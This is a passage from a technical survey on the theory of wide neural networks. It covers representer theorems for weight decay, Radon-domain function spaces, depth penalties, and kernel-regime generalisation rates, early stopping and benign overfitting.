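The results above describe global minima. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned visibly different functions, which can happen because the minimiser is not unique. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden units and λ = 10⁻³. When the biases were penalised, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest possible for their data. When the biases were free, the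 kinks were scattered and part of the curve looked smooth. With small initial weights, both versions learned functions with few kinks.

Gradient descent can also get stuck. For the labels +1, −1, +1 and −1 at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, the lowest cost with free biases is 6, but Drabik and colleagues find plateaus at 7 and 11 where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement. Adding a skip connection leaves the optimal functions unchanged and removes the plateaus. They prove that with the skip connection, every point satisfying the first-order conditions in this classification problem is a global minimum.

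A network that starts in the kernel regime approaches such solutions in stages. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, study gradient flow from large initial weights, with the biases penalised. The network first fits the data quickly while its tangent kernel barely changes. Its outputs are then close to those of kernel ridge regression with that kernel.

Weight decay acts much more slowly. Plain gradient flow keeps constant the difference between a unit's squared output weight and the sum of its squared hidden weight and squared bias. Weight decay makes this difference shrink like exp(−2λt), so the units gradually become balanced. As the weights shrink, so does the kernel, and the training error left by the ridge penalty grows. This error pulls the hidden weights towards a few directions. The analysis of these later stages relies partly on assumptions drawn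 from experiments, such as that no unit switches on or off at any data point.

In their main experiment, a network of 200 units learned from four points sampled from a function with two kinks. The training error was lowest at epoch 447, when the units' directions were still widely scattered. By epoch 80,000 the units had gathered into two tight groups and the learned function was close to the true one.

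## Many inputs and many layers: representer theorems beyond Hilbert spaces

With one input, a ReLU unit bends the function at a single point, and weight decay penalises the total bending, ∫ |f″| dx. With d inputs, the unit (w·x − b)₊ bends the function along the whole hyperplane w·x = b, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. As before, balancing the weights reduces the weight decay penalty to Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ when the biases are unpenalised. To write this penalty in terms of the function alone, we need a counterpart of f″ that measures how much a function bends along each hyperplane.

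### Recovering the units with the Radon transform

The Radon transform ℛf(w, b) is the integral of f over the hyperplane with unit normal w at signed distance b from the origin. CT scanners measure this transform for slices of the body. Each X-ray gives the total density along one line, and a computer reconstructs the slice from lines in many directions.

With two inputs, a single unit f(x) = (w₀·x − b₀)₊, where ‖w₀‖ = 1, is zero on one side of a crease and a tilted plane on the other. Its Laplacian, the sum of its second partial derivatives, is zero except on the crease, where it is a spike of mass 1 per unit length. The integral of the Laplacian along a line that crosses the crease at angle φ is 1/|sin φ|, and shifting the line sideways does not change this value. Along a line parallel to the crease, the integral is zero unless the line coincides with the crease.

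The last step is a filter, which CT reconstruction also uses. For each direction w, it multiplies the Fourier transform in b by |ω|^(d − 1). This factor is zero at ω = 0, so the filter removes anything constant in b, including the contributions from crossing lines, and leaves a point mass at the crease. The rigorous proof treats the spikes as distributions. He and Tian (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain L^p Ridge Integral Spaces*, write the result as a mass of ½ at (w₀, b₀) and another ½ at (−w₀, −b₀), which label the same hyperplane.

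For a whole network, these steps give a point mass of size vⱼ‖wⱼ‖ for each crease and remove any affine part (a linear function plus a constant). If a function needs infinitely many units, the point masses can merge into a density over hyperplanes.

### The cost of a function of d inputs

The representation cost is the total absolute mass that this procedure produces. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, proved this for networks with free biases and an unpenalised skip connection:

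R(f) = c ∫ |ℛ(−Δ)^((d + 1)/2) f|,

where the integral runs over all hyperplanes and the constant c makes a single unit with weights of length 1 cost 1. The fractional power of the Laplacian Δ combines the Laplacian with the filter. With one input there is nothing to filter, and R(f) is ∫ |f″| dx. The penalty that Jin and Montúfar found for gradient descent applies the same operator but squares the result.

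No kernel has R as its norm, because R violates the identity ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², which holds in every Hilbert space. If f and g are two units with different creases and R(f) = R(g) = 1, then R(f + g) = R(f − g) = 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

Ongie and colleagues also showed that a function of d inputs has a finite R-norm if its derivatives up to order d + 1 are absolutely integrable. This condition is far from necessary, since a single ReLU unit has a finite R-norm but lacks even a second derivative. For smooth bumps that vanish outside a ball of radius ε, the R-norm grows like 1/ε as ε shrinks, because shrinking the bump by some factor lengthens every hidden weight vector by the same factor. In the Sobolev space of the random-feature kernel, the squared norm of the same bump grows like 1/ε³.

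To approximate some simple-looking functions ever more closely, a network with one hidden layer needs a total weight that grows without bound. One such function is the square pyramid (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊, which has height 1 and only a few flat faces. Its creases stop at the corners, but the crease of a unit is an infinite line, so the network can end a crease only by cancelling it against many others. With a second hidden layer, four units produce |x₁| + |x₂|, a fifth produces the pyramid, and half the sum of the squared weights is 4.5.

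### A representer theorem with learned positions

Now return to regression and minimise a loss on the n predictions plus λR(f). Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that some minimiser has the form

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ(wₖ·x − bₖ)₊ + an affine function,

with at most n − d − 1 hidden units. Their theorem assumes a strictly convex loss that grows without bound as the predictions do. The data must also determine an affine function uniquely, so the inputs cannot all lie on one hyperplane. Ongie and Parhi drop the convexity assumption and give a bound of n units. They also show that any network with at least n units that reaches the global minimum of the weight-decay problem solves the problem over functions.

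The Carathéodory argument from the one-input case also works here, which is why about n units are enough. The general proof uses extreme points, which are the functions with penalty at most 1 that are not the average of two other such functions. Up to adding an affine function, these are the single units ±(w·x − b)₊.

Proving that a minimiser exists takes more work. The set of hyperplanes is unbounded, so some creases might move off to infinity in a sequence of ever better networks. But a unit whose crease is far from the data is affine on the data, so the unpenalised affine part can replace it. The second problem arises with several inputs, where the Laplacian is zero for functions such as x₁² − x₂², which would then go unpenalised. Parhi and Nowak exclude these by admitting only functions that grow at most linearly.

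### Comparison with the kernel theorem

| | Kernel version | Total-variation version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | increasing function of a Hilbert-space norm | total absolute mass over hyperplanes |
| Why about n terms are enough | an orthogonal part changes no prediction | extreme points are single units |
| Building blocks | k(·, xᵢ), known before fitting | units whose hyperplanes depend on the outputs |
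| Minimisers of this form | all | at least one |
| Squared loss, λ > 0 | one minimiser | often infinitely many |
| Computation | n linear equations | non-convex in the weights |

Both theorems need f(x) to depend continuously on f. The total-variation version also needs this continuity under a weaker notion of convergence, for which every sequence of functions with bounded penalty has a limit point. The existence of these limit points does part of what completeness does in the Hilbert-space argument.

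In the four-point example, n − d − 1 = 2, and the extreme minimisers are the curves with one or two kinks between x = 1 and x = 2. The curve with a rounded top is a continuous average of two-kink curves, so it is also a minimiser, but it is not a finite network. In general, Parhi and Nowak prove that at least one solution is a finite network, and Unser's later work shows that every extreme point of the solution set is a finite network.

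With 1,000 data points and ten inputs, kernel ridge regression solves 1,000 linear equations, whereas a network with 1,000 hidden units has about 12,000 parameters and a non-convex training problem. Fixing a grid of hyperplanes would make the problem convex, but each hyperplane is described by ten numbers, and allowing 20 values for each number would give about 10¹³ candidates. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, therefore value the theorem for its conceptual content, because it shows that a finite network is enough and limits the width the optimum can need.

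The lack of uniqueness matters less when the data are dense and free of noise. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) studies functions on the unit ball with a modified norm that penalises units less if their creases are near the boundary. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest data point. For ReLU units, every interpolating function of smallest norm has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times h^(3/4). The bound covers all the minimisers because two functions that agree at the data and have bounded norm cannot differ much in between. The exponent is the best possible if the data points keep a distance proportional to h from the boundary. Halving h reduces the worst-case error by about 40%.

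### Reproducing kernel Banach spaces

A Banach space is a complete normed vector space whose norm need not come from an inner product. Bartolucci and colleagues define a reproducing kernel Banach space as a Banach space of functions in which |f(x)| ≤ Cₓ‖f‖ for every x, with a constant Cₓ that may depend on x. The same condition characterises an RKHS among Hilbert spaces of functions.

For networks, we can build such a space from a function κ(x, θ) that gives the output at x of a unit with parameters θ. Every f in the space is an integral ∫ κ(x, θ) dμ(θ), where μ assigns positive and negative weight to the possible units, and ‖f‖ is the smallest total absolute weight that produces f. If we instead require μ to have a density and define ‖f‖ as the smallest root integrated square of a density that produces f, we get the RKHS of the random-feature kernel. On a bounded set of parameters, the RKHS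 is the smaller of the two spaces, because a density with a finite integrated square also has a finite absolute integral.

Unlike an RKHS kernel, κ is not symmetric, since its first argument is an input and its second is a unit. With the ReLU, a unit with a distant crease can have a very large output at x, so the integral may diverge. Bartolucci and colleagues multiply each unit by a factor that shrinks as its parameters grow. Ongie and Parhi instead subtract an affine function from each unit so that the remainder tends to zero as the crease moves away. Their version keeps ordinary weight decay as the penalty but adds a free affine term to the solution.

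### From squares to absolute values

The squared and absolute penalties are the cases p = 2 and p = 1 of the penalty ∫ |α|ᵖ, where α is a density over hyperplanes that describes f. Unser (2022), in *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, proved a representer theorem for all p from 1 to 2. With p = 2, the solution is a sum of radial functions centred at the data, plus an affine function. With p = 1, where α may include point masses, at least one solution is a network with one hidden layer.

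To see how one case turns into the other, fix the predictions at the data and look for the cheapest density. For p > 1, setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a constant,

|α(w, b)| = |g(w, b)|^(1/(p − 1)), where g(w, b) = Σᵢ cᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)₊,

and α has the sign of g. Only the n numbers cᵢ are unknown. With p = 2 the density equals g, so f is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, each built from the cubed distance ‖x − xᵢ‖³. As p decreases towards 1, the exponent grows and the density concentrates where |g| is largest.

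| p | Exponent 1/(p − 1) | Density where \|g\| is 90% of its peak, relative to the density at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 81% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 35% |
| 1.01 | 100 | 0.003% |

In the limit, only the peaks remain, and each one corresponds to a unit. The best density is unique for every p above 1, but the equations for the cᵢ are no longer linear when p < 2.

He and Tian compare the resulting function spaces with Sobolev spaces on a bounded region. For ReLU units and p = 2, the space is exactly the Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2, as Bach and others had found by different routes. For other values of p strictly between 1 and infinity, the space contains all functions with (d + 3)/2 + δ derivatives, and every function in it has at least (d + 3)/2 − δ derivatives, where δ = (d − 1)|1/p − ½|. No single order describes the space in these cases. The derivatives here must have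 finite integrated p-th powers.

| p | Three inputs: order that members must have | Three inputs: order that guarantees membership | Ten inputs: order that members must have | Ten inputs: order that guarantees membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 (limit) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The theorem does not cover p = 1, but the limiting orders fit what we know about that case. The upper one, d + 1, is the order in the sufficient condition that Ongie and colleagues proved. The gap widens with d because ordinary smoothness does not account for direction. A function with a sharp crease along one hyperplane may have a smaller norm than a much smoother function that varies in every direction.

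### Composing layers

Theories of deeper networks differ mainly in how they combine the penalties on individual layers. In *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning*, Parhi and Nowak (2026) treat each layer as a function with several outputs and a finite total-variation penalty. A deep function is a composition of such layers, and its penalty is the sum of the layers' penalties. The number of outputs of layer ℓ, d_ℓ, is fixed in advance.

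If this problem has a minimiser, it has one that is a ReLU network with at most min(n², n·d_ℓ) hidden units in layer ℓ. With n = 100 data points and d_ℓ = 20, 2,000 units per layer are enough, and 10,000 are enough for any d_ℓ. Every layer has a skip connection. Layer ℓ passes only d_ℓ numbers to the next layer, so the weight matrices between hidden layers have rank at most d_ℓ.

The condition that a minimiser exists can fail. The function f(x) = |x| has penalty 2 with one hidden layer. With two layers, the first can compute 100x, which is linear and therefore unpenalised, and the second can compute |z|/100, which has penalty 0.02. Replacing 100 by larger numbers brings the penalty as close to zero as we like. So with squared loss, at least two layers and inner layers no narrower than the input, the problem has no minimiser unless an affine function fits the data perfectly. Penalising the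 affine part of each layer prevents this.

The example also shows that the penalty depends on how we split f into layers. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, in *Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks*, remove this dependence by taking the smallest total over all ways of splitting f. Their layers have a full norm, which leaves no free rescaling. The layers can also pass on infinitely many numbers, which removes the rank restriction. They prove that finite width is still enough in every layer, assuming that each unit's output, multiplied by a suitable factor, tends to zero as its parameters go to infinity.

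### Weight decay in deep networks

Practitioners usually penalise the sum of all squared weights in an ordinary network, rather than using either of these penalties. Ongie and Parhi study the representation cost R_L of this penalty for ReLU networks with L layers of weights, so that L = 2 means one hidden layer. Two properties determine the geometry of R_L. To multiply f by c > 0, we can multiply each of the L weight matrices by c^(1/L) and adjust the biases, which multiplies the cost by c^(2/L). To add two functions, we can place their networks side by side, so R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g).

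With L = 2 the cost is proportional to the size of f, as a norm should be. With L = 4, doubling f raises the cost by a factor of only √2. Raising R_L to the power L/2 restores proportionality but weakens the triangle inequality:

Q(f + g) ≤ 2^(L/2 − 1)·(Q(f) + Q(g)), where Q = R_L^(L/2).

A function with this property is a quasi-seminorm. The extra factor is 1 for L = 2, 2 for L = 4 and 16 for L = 10.

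For a network with L layers and no activation functions, suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by L. The smallest penalty with which the network can compute a given matrix is Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values. The maps (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0) and (x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂) each have a smallest penalty of 1 at every depth, but the smallest penalty for their average, (x₁/2, x₂/2), depends on depth.

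| Layers of weights L | Cost of each map | Cost of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.74 |

For L > 2 the average lies outside the set of functions with penalty at most 1, so this set is not convex. Ongie and Parhi prove that the corresponding set for ReLU networks with L > 2 is also not convex, provided there are at least two inputs and two outputs and the input region has a non-empty interior. The result therefore doesn't cover regression with a single output. Where it does apply, no norm has the same unit ball as the penalty, and a convex loss no longer guarantees that the problem over functions is convex. Ongie and Parhi still obtain a representer theorem with finite width.

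The spaces also grow with depth. Ongie and Parhi show that some functions, such as the square pyramid, have finite cost with two hidden layers but not with one.

### A norm under which depth adds little

A triangle wave with 512 peaks shows how much the answer depends on the penalty. On [0, 1] with height 1, its slope changes by 2,048 at each of 1,023 kinks, so its penalty with one hidden layer is about 2.1 million. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each produces the same wave exactly by folding the interval repeatedly, and half the sum of its squared weights is at most 191. Each further layer adds 20 to this total.

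Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, define a norm for which this advantage disappears. They start from affine functions with bounded weights and biases on a bounded region. For each new layer, they apply the activation function to the functions in the set, then take all linear combinations whose absolute coefficients sum to at most 1, together with their limits. The norm of f is the smallest factor by which we must scale the final set to include f. The sets are convex by construction, so this is a true norm at every depth. For ReLU networks it equals the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path.

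With one input, the set for any depth lies inside a fixed multiple of the set for one hidden layer, so the wave's norm stays of the order of millions however many layers we use. Weight decay adds the squared weights of the layers, whereas the path norm multiplies the weights along each route, so repeated stretching and folding increases the weight decay penalty much less than the path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak show that, with several inputs too, functions of bounded norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any single direction. They conclude that many well-known benefits of depth for high-frequency functions come from compounded rescaling between layers, not from repeating the nonlinearity.

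| Framework | Network | Penalty | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parhi and Nowak | ReLU, skip connections, fixed d_ℓ | sum of layer costs | a minimiser exists |
| Bartolucci and colleagues | general activations, hidden layers of any dimension | smallest sum of layer norms | unit outputs vanish for large parameters |
| Ongie and Parhi | ReLU, L layers of weights | sum of squared weights | L > 2 and at least two inputs and outputs for non-convexity |
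| Nakhleh and Nowak | general activations, bounded input region | path norm for ReLU | bounded weights and biases in the first layer |

Only the penalty studied by Ongie and Parhi matches ordinary weight decay in a deep network. The path norm is easier to analyse, and Nakhleh and Nowak show that, after suitable normalisation, their sets also contain the ReLU networks for which several other penalties are small. All four frameworks describe global minimisers, but there is no general proof yet that gradient descent reaches them in deep networks.

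## Generalisation with a fixed kernel

Once we know which function a wide network selects, we still need to determine how close it is to f*. We can learn a good deal about this when the network acts as a kernel method, because the fit is then linear in the data and we can follow the signal and the noise separately, one eigenfunction of the kernel at a time.

### Bias and variance

Write f* = Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ, where the eᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the μᵢ its eigenvalues, so that ‖f*‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/μᵢ. Suppose that the eigenfunctions are also orthonormal when we average over the n data points instead of over the whole input distribution. For large n this is nearly true of the first few. The average of yₖeᵢ(xₖ) over the data then equals cᵢ plus noise of variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of each εₖ. Kernel ridge regression multiplies this average by μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ), where ρ = λ/n, so the expected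 excess risk is

Σᵢ (ρ/(μᵢ + ρ))² cᵢ² + (σ²/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ))².

The first sum is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the signal. Since 4μᵢρ ≤ (μᵢ + ρ)², the squared bias is at most ρ‖f*‖²/4. The second part is the variance, the error from noise that passes through the filter. Each term in its sum is close to 1 if μᵢ is much larger than ρ and close to 0 if μᵢ is much smaller. The variance is therefore roughly σ²/n times the number of eigenvalues above ρ.

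For the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1], the second sum is about 1/(4√ρ). With ‖f*‖ = 1, σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the total ρ/4 + 1/(4n√ρ) is smallest at ρ = 0.0063. The bias then contributes at most 0.0016 and the variance 0.0032.

### Learning rates on Sobolev classes

In d dimensions the number of waves with frequency up to k grows like kᵈ. If the kernel's space is H^s, its eigenvalue at frequency k falls like k^(−2s), so the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−2s/d). About ρ^(−d/(2s)) eigenvalues then exceed ρ. Setting the bias ρ equal to the variance ρ^(−d/(2s))/n gives ρ = n^(−2s/(2s + d)), and the excess risk shrinks at the same rate:

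n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

With one input, the error rate is n^(−2/3) for smoothness of order 1 and n^(−4/5) for order 2. At n = 1,000 these are about 0.010 and 0.004, ignoring constants. The error is lower for the smoother class because the fit has to estimate only about 4 coefficients instead of 10.

This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can improve on it over the whole class. A function built from N eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of about N^(−2s/d), each with coefficient δ or −δ, has norm about 1 if δ² = N^(−2s/d − 1). If δ² is also no larger than σ²/n, the noise hides the signs well enough that any estimator will get many of them wrong, with a squared error of about Nδ² = N^(−2s/d). This error is largest at the smallest N allowed, about n^(d/(2s + d)), which gives the rate above.

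The calculation assumed that the eigenfunctions are orthonormal on the data. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version without that assumption, for gradient descent with a fixed kernel. They describe the kernel by a number γ such that at most about ρ^(−γ) eigenvalues exceed ρ, and the target by a number β such that Σᵢ cᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β) is finite. After training time t, the excess risk is at most of order

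t^γ/n + 1/t^(2β),

apart from logarithms and some smaller terms. A Sobolev kernel has γ = d/(2s), and a target in the kernel's own space has β = ½, so the best t gives the same rate as before.

### Many inputs

For a fixed order s, the exponent in the rate tends to zero as d grows. This does not happen for the two ReLU kernels, because their Sobolev orders grow with d. The NTK has s = (d + 1)/2, so its rate is n^(−(d + 1)/(2d + 1)), which is never slower than 1/√n. The next table gives the rates at n = 1,000, omitting constants. Its last column is for functions of order 3/2, the borderline for a function with a kink.

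| Inputs d | NTK, order (d + 1)/2 | Random-feature kernel, order (d + 3)/2 | Fixed order 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.82 |

The numbers in the kernel columns stay small only because the class of functions shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The NTK's rate applies to functions with 5.5 square-integrable derivatives when there are ten inputs and 50.5 when there are a hundred, so kinked functions don't become any faster to learn.

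For Lipschitz functions of d inputs, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(2 + d)), so with ten inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, prove this rate for trained networks with a smooth activation, but when the outputs are noisy they also require f* to lie in the NTK's space. They note that this space contains the even functions on the sphere with about d/2 bounded derivatives.

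A wide network can still learn a target f* outside the kernel's space, but more slowly. El Khoury and colleagues show that if f* has Sobolev order r up to (d + 1)/2, a wide ReLU network that stops training at a time suited to r has expected excess risk of order n^(−2r/(2r + d)), up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate for order r, so the kernel does not slow learning in these larger Sobolev classes.

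### Stopping early

For gradient flow, the filter factor is 1 − exp(−μᵢt), so training time t corresponds to 1/ρ. The squared bias is at most ‖f*‖²/(2et), and the variance is roughly σ²/n times the number of eigenvalues above 1/t. The best training time is therefore of order n^(2s/(2s + d)).

Ridge regression and early stopping differ for very smooth targets. If f* is a single eigenfunction, the squared bias of ridge regression falls like ρ² as ρ shrinks, but for gradient flow it falls exponentially with t. More generally, extra smoothness continues to help early stopping after it has stopped helping ridge regression.

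Lai and colleagues extend the early-stopping result to networks with one-dimensional inputs. Earlier proofs had shown that the output of a wide network converges to that of NTK regression at each fixed input. This does not guarantee that the excess risk converges, because excess risk averages over all inputs and a network could be close at any chosen input but have large errors elsewhere. They prove that the largest gap over all inputs and all training times tends to zero as the width grows, so the network's excess risk converges to that of NTK regression uniformly over time.

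If f* lies in the NTK's space, which has order 1 here, and training stops at a time of order n^(2/3), then with high probability the network's excess risk is at most a constant times n^(−2/3), which is the minimax rate. For n = 1,000, the stopping time is 100 up to a constant factor.

In practice we do not know the constant. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang and Li, 2024) computes a stopping time from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the data. The rule stops training around when variance overtakes bias. It works for any distribution of bounded inputs, but it needs the noise level σ. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest holding back some of the data and stopping when the error on it is lowest, though they do not analyse this.

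### Interpolating noisy data

If training continues much longer, the network also fits the noise. For evenly spaced inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n NTK matrix is of order 1/n, so the last component takes a time of order n² to fit. Soon after that, as we saw earlier, the network almost exactly follows the straight lines joining neighbouring data points. Lai and colleagues prove that its excess risk is then above a positive constant that does not depend on n.

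At a fraction u of the way between two neighbouring data points, the interpolating network's prediction contains the noise (1 − u)εᵢ + uεᵢ₊₁, which has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². Averaging this variance over u gives 2σ²/3. Adding data brings the points closer together but doesn't change the average. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, the interpolating network has an excess risk of about 0.67, whereas stopping early would give one of order 0.01.

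Smoother interpolation increases the mean squared error due to noise, because a stiffer curve forced through every noisy point overshoots more between them. For the cubic spline through evenly spaced points with noise variance σ², this error averages 0.87σ² away from the ends, and it approaches σ² as the order of the spline increases.

Statisticians call overfitting benign if the excess risk of the interpolating function tends to zero. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes two worse cases: tempered overfitting, where the fit is roughly right but clearly degraded, as with the joins, and catastrophic overfitting, where the fit is wrong almost everywhere.

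Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, show that this is typical of fixed kernels in fixed dimension. Their main theorem covers kernels whose space is H^s with s between d/2 and 3d/4, and it applies to any function that meets two conditions:

- its training error is below the noise variance σ² by some fixed fraction;
- its norm is at most a constant multiple of the norm of the smallest-norm interpolating function.

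Every such function has an excess risk of at least cσ², where c > 0 does not depend on n. Even a fit that does not interpolate, with a training error of half the noise variance, fails to approach f*, however much data we collect. Stopping gradient flow late or using a tiny ridge penalty does not help, since gradient flow satisfies the norm condition at all times.

In outline, the proof shows that an overfitted function must differ from f* by a noticeable amount at a constant fraction of the data points. A function of moderate norm cannot return to f* within a short distance, so each of these errors spreads over a region of volume about 1/n. Since the number of such regions is proportional to n, the total error does not shrink as n grows.

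For kernels on the sphere that depend only on x·x′, Haas and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected excess risk for every Sobolev order above d/2, which covers ReLU networks of every depth. The bound applies once t exceeds a multiple of n^(2s/d), or ρ falls below a multiple of n^(−2s/d). The n-th eigenvalue is about n^(−2s/d), so by then noise can affect about n components of the fit.

The harm from training too long grows gradually between the best stopping time and this threshold. For the NTK with one input and n = 1,000, the best time is about 100 and the threshold is about a million. The variance grows roughly like √t/n, so at t = 10,000 it is about ten times its value at the best time. With ten inputs, the best time is about 37 and the threshold is about 2,000, which leaves much less room for error in choosing when to stop.

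### The label-noise experiments

These results seem to conflict with the widely reported observation that neural networks which fit their training data perfectly often predict well. Lai and colleagues argue that the experiments behind this observation usually train classifiers only until every training label is correct, which can happen long before the loss reaches zero. They train a network with 1,000 hidden units on four points with outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1. Under both squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the network classifies all four points correctly well before it fits the output values.

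They then test how the gap depends on label noise. In one experiment they draw 100 points at random from a three-dimensional cube, divide the cube into eight equal smaller cubes, and label each point by the small cube that contains it. With probability p, they replace each label with one of the eight chosen at random. They train networks with 10,000 hidden units for p = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and measure accuracy on 1,000 new points.

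With p = 0, the model first gets all training labels right very close to the time when its test accuracy peaks, and its test accuracy is nearly the same at both times. The gap widens as p increases. AlexNet, a convolutional network, shows the same pattern when trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Lai and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is an accidental form of early stopping, which works when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

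This is a plausible account of those classification experiments, but the case p = 0 is weak evidence about overfitting because its labels contain no noise to fit. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári prove that without noise, a network trained to convergence still reaches the best rate for Lipschitz functions. AlexNet is also not in the kernel regime, so the theorems do not apply to it, and the experiment is evidence only that the timing is similar.

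### Interpolation without harm

Haas and colleagues also construct kernels whose interpolating functions do approach f*, in any fixed dimension. They start from an ordinary kernel k̃ and add a narrow spike:

k(x, x′) = k̃(x, x′) + λ exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ).

If γ is much smaller than the gaps between data points, the spike adds λ when x = x′ and almost nothing between different data points. The kernel matrix is then K̃ + λI, where K̃ is the matrix of k̃. At a new input away from the data the spike also contributes almost nothing, so the ridgeless fit there is

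f(x) = k̃(x, X)(K̃ + λI)⁻¹y,

which is kernel ridge regression with k̃. At a data point xᵢ, the row k(xᵢ, X) is row i of K̃ + λI, and the prediction is exactly yᵢ. The function follows the ridge fit almost everywhere and jumps to each noisy output in a thin spike.

Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk tends to zero if the height and width of the spike shrink suitably with n. The result requires that the inputs do not clump together, that k̃ can approximate every continuous function, and that the outputs have a finite mean square, but f* can otherwise be any function. If f* has a Sobolev order above d/2, a suitable choice of k̃ and spike height achieves the minimax rate up to a factor of log² n. The width has to be slightly below n^(−2/d), which is about the distance between the closest two of n random points. For n = 1,000, n^(−2/d) is about one millionth when d = 1 and about 0.25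 when d = 10.

The inconsistency theorem does not apply because the spikes break its norm condition. With 1,000 evenly spaced points on [0, 1] and γ equal to one hundredth of the spacing, adding a spike at each point to an accurate smooth fit raises the excess risk by only 0.01σ², compared with 0.67σ² for the joins. But the spikes' integrated squared slope is about 100 million σ², compared with 2 million σ² for joins through pure noise. Minimising an H¹ norm whose definition does not change with n will therefore always select the joins over the spikes.

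Spikes have a small norm under the spiky kernel, and this norm changes with n. For each n, the kernel's function space can be the same Sobolev space as that of k̃, but the constant factors relating the two norms grow without limit as n increases. Haas and colleagues conclude that two kernels with the same function space can have arbitrarily different prediction errors, so the fact that shallow and deep ReLU networks share a function space does not prove that depth is irrelevant in the kernel regime.

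Adding a small, fast wave to the activation function has a similar effect in a network. Haas and colleagues train networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. With the ReLU alone, the test error rises as the network fits the noise. With the activation ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4), the network also fits every point, but its test error stays close to the best possible. Removing the wave from the trained network leaves a smooth curve close to f*. Haas and colleagues demonstrate this on only one very small data set and leave open how to design such activations for more complex networks.

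### When the dimension grows with n

If d grows with n, ordinary kernels can behave as if they had a narrow spike. On the unit sphere, many kernels are sums of terms bⱼ(x·x′)ʲ with non-negative coefficients. The inner product x·x′ is 1 when x = x′ and typically about 1/√d in size for two random points. With d = 1,000, (x·x′)³ is about 0.00003 for different points. Even with n = 10,000 points, the terms of degree three and above add little more than a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, as a narrow spike would. The ridgeless fit is then close to ridge regression with the remaining terms, which are polynomials of degree at most two.

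Researchers have proved benign overfitting for kernel regression in such settings, but what makes the noise harmless also keeps the kernel from learning much beyond low-degree polynomials. Haas and colleagues describe the class of functions that rotation-invariant kernels can learn in this regime as quite limited.

The same effect can be seen in the eigenvalues. For linear regression, Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler showed that benign overfitting requires an effective rank much larger than n, so that the noise spreads thinly over many directions. The effective rank here is the sum of the eigenvalues beyond roughly the n-th, divided by the largest of them. If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−a) with a > 1, it is about n/(a − 1). For the NTK on a d-dimensional sphere, a = (d + 1)/d, so the effective rank is about d·n. Its ratio to n therefore stays roughly constant as n grows in fixed dimension,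 but increases with d.

This suggests that overfitting should become milder in higher dimensions. However, the linear-regression theory assumes random, unstructured features, and this assumption fails for eigenfunctions with few inputs. The proofs by Haas and colleagues do not show how the constant c depends on d.

### Deep networks and their widths

Zhou and colleagues extend the early-stopping rates to ReLU networks with L hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with a constant step size. They split the network's error into four parts:

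1. the gap between the network and its linearisation;
2. the gap between the linearisation and gradient descent with the finite network's kernel;
3. the gap between that kernel's fit and the fit of the infinite-width kernel;
4. the excess risk of the infinite-width kernel's fit.

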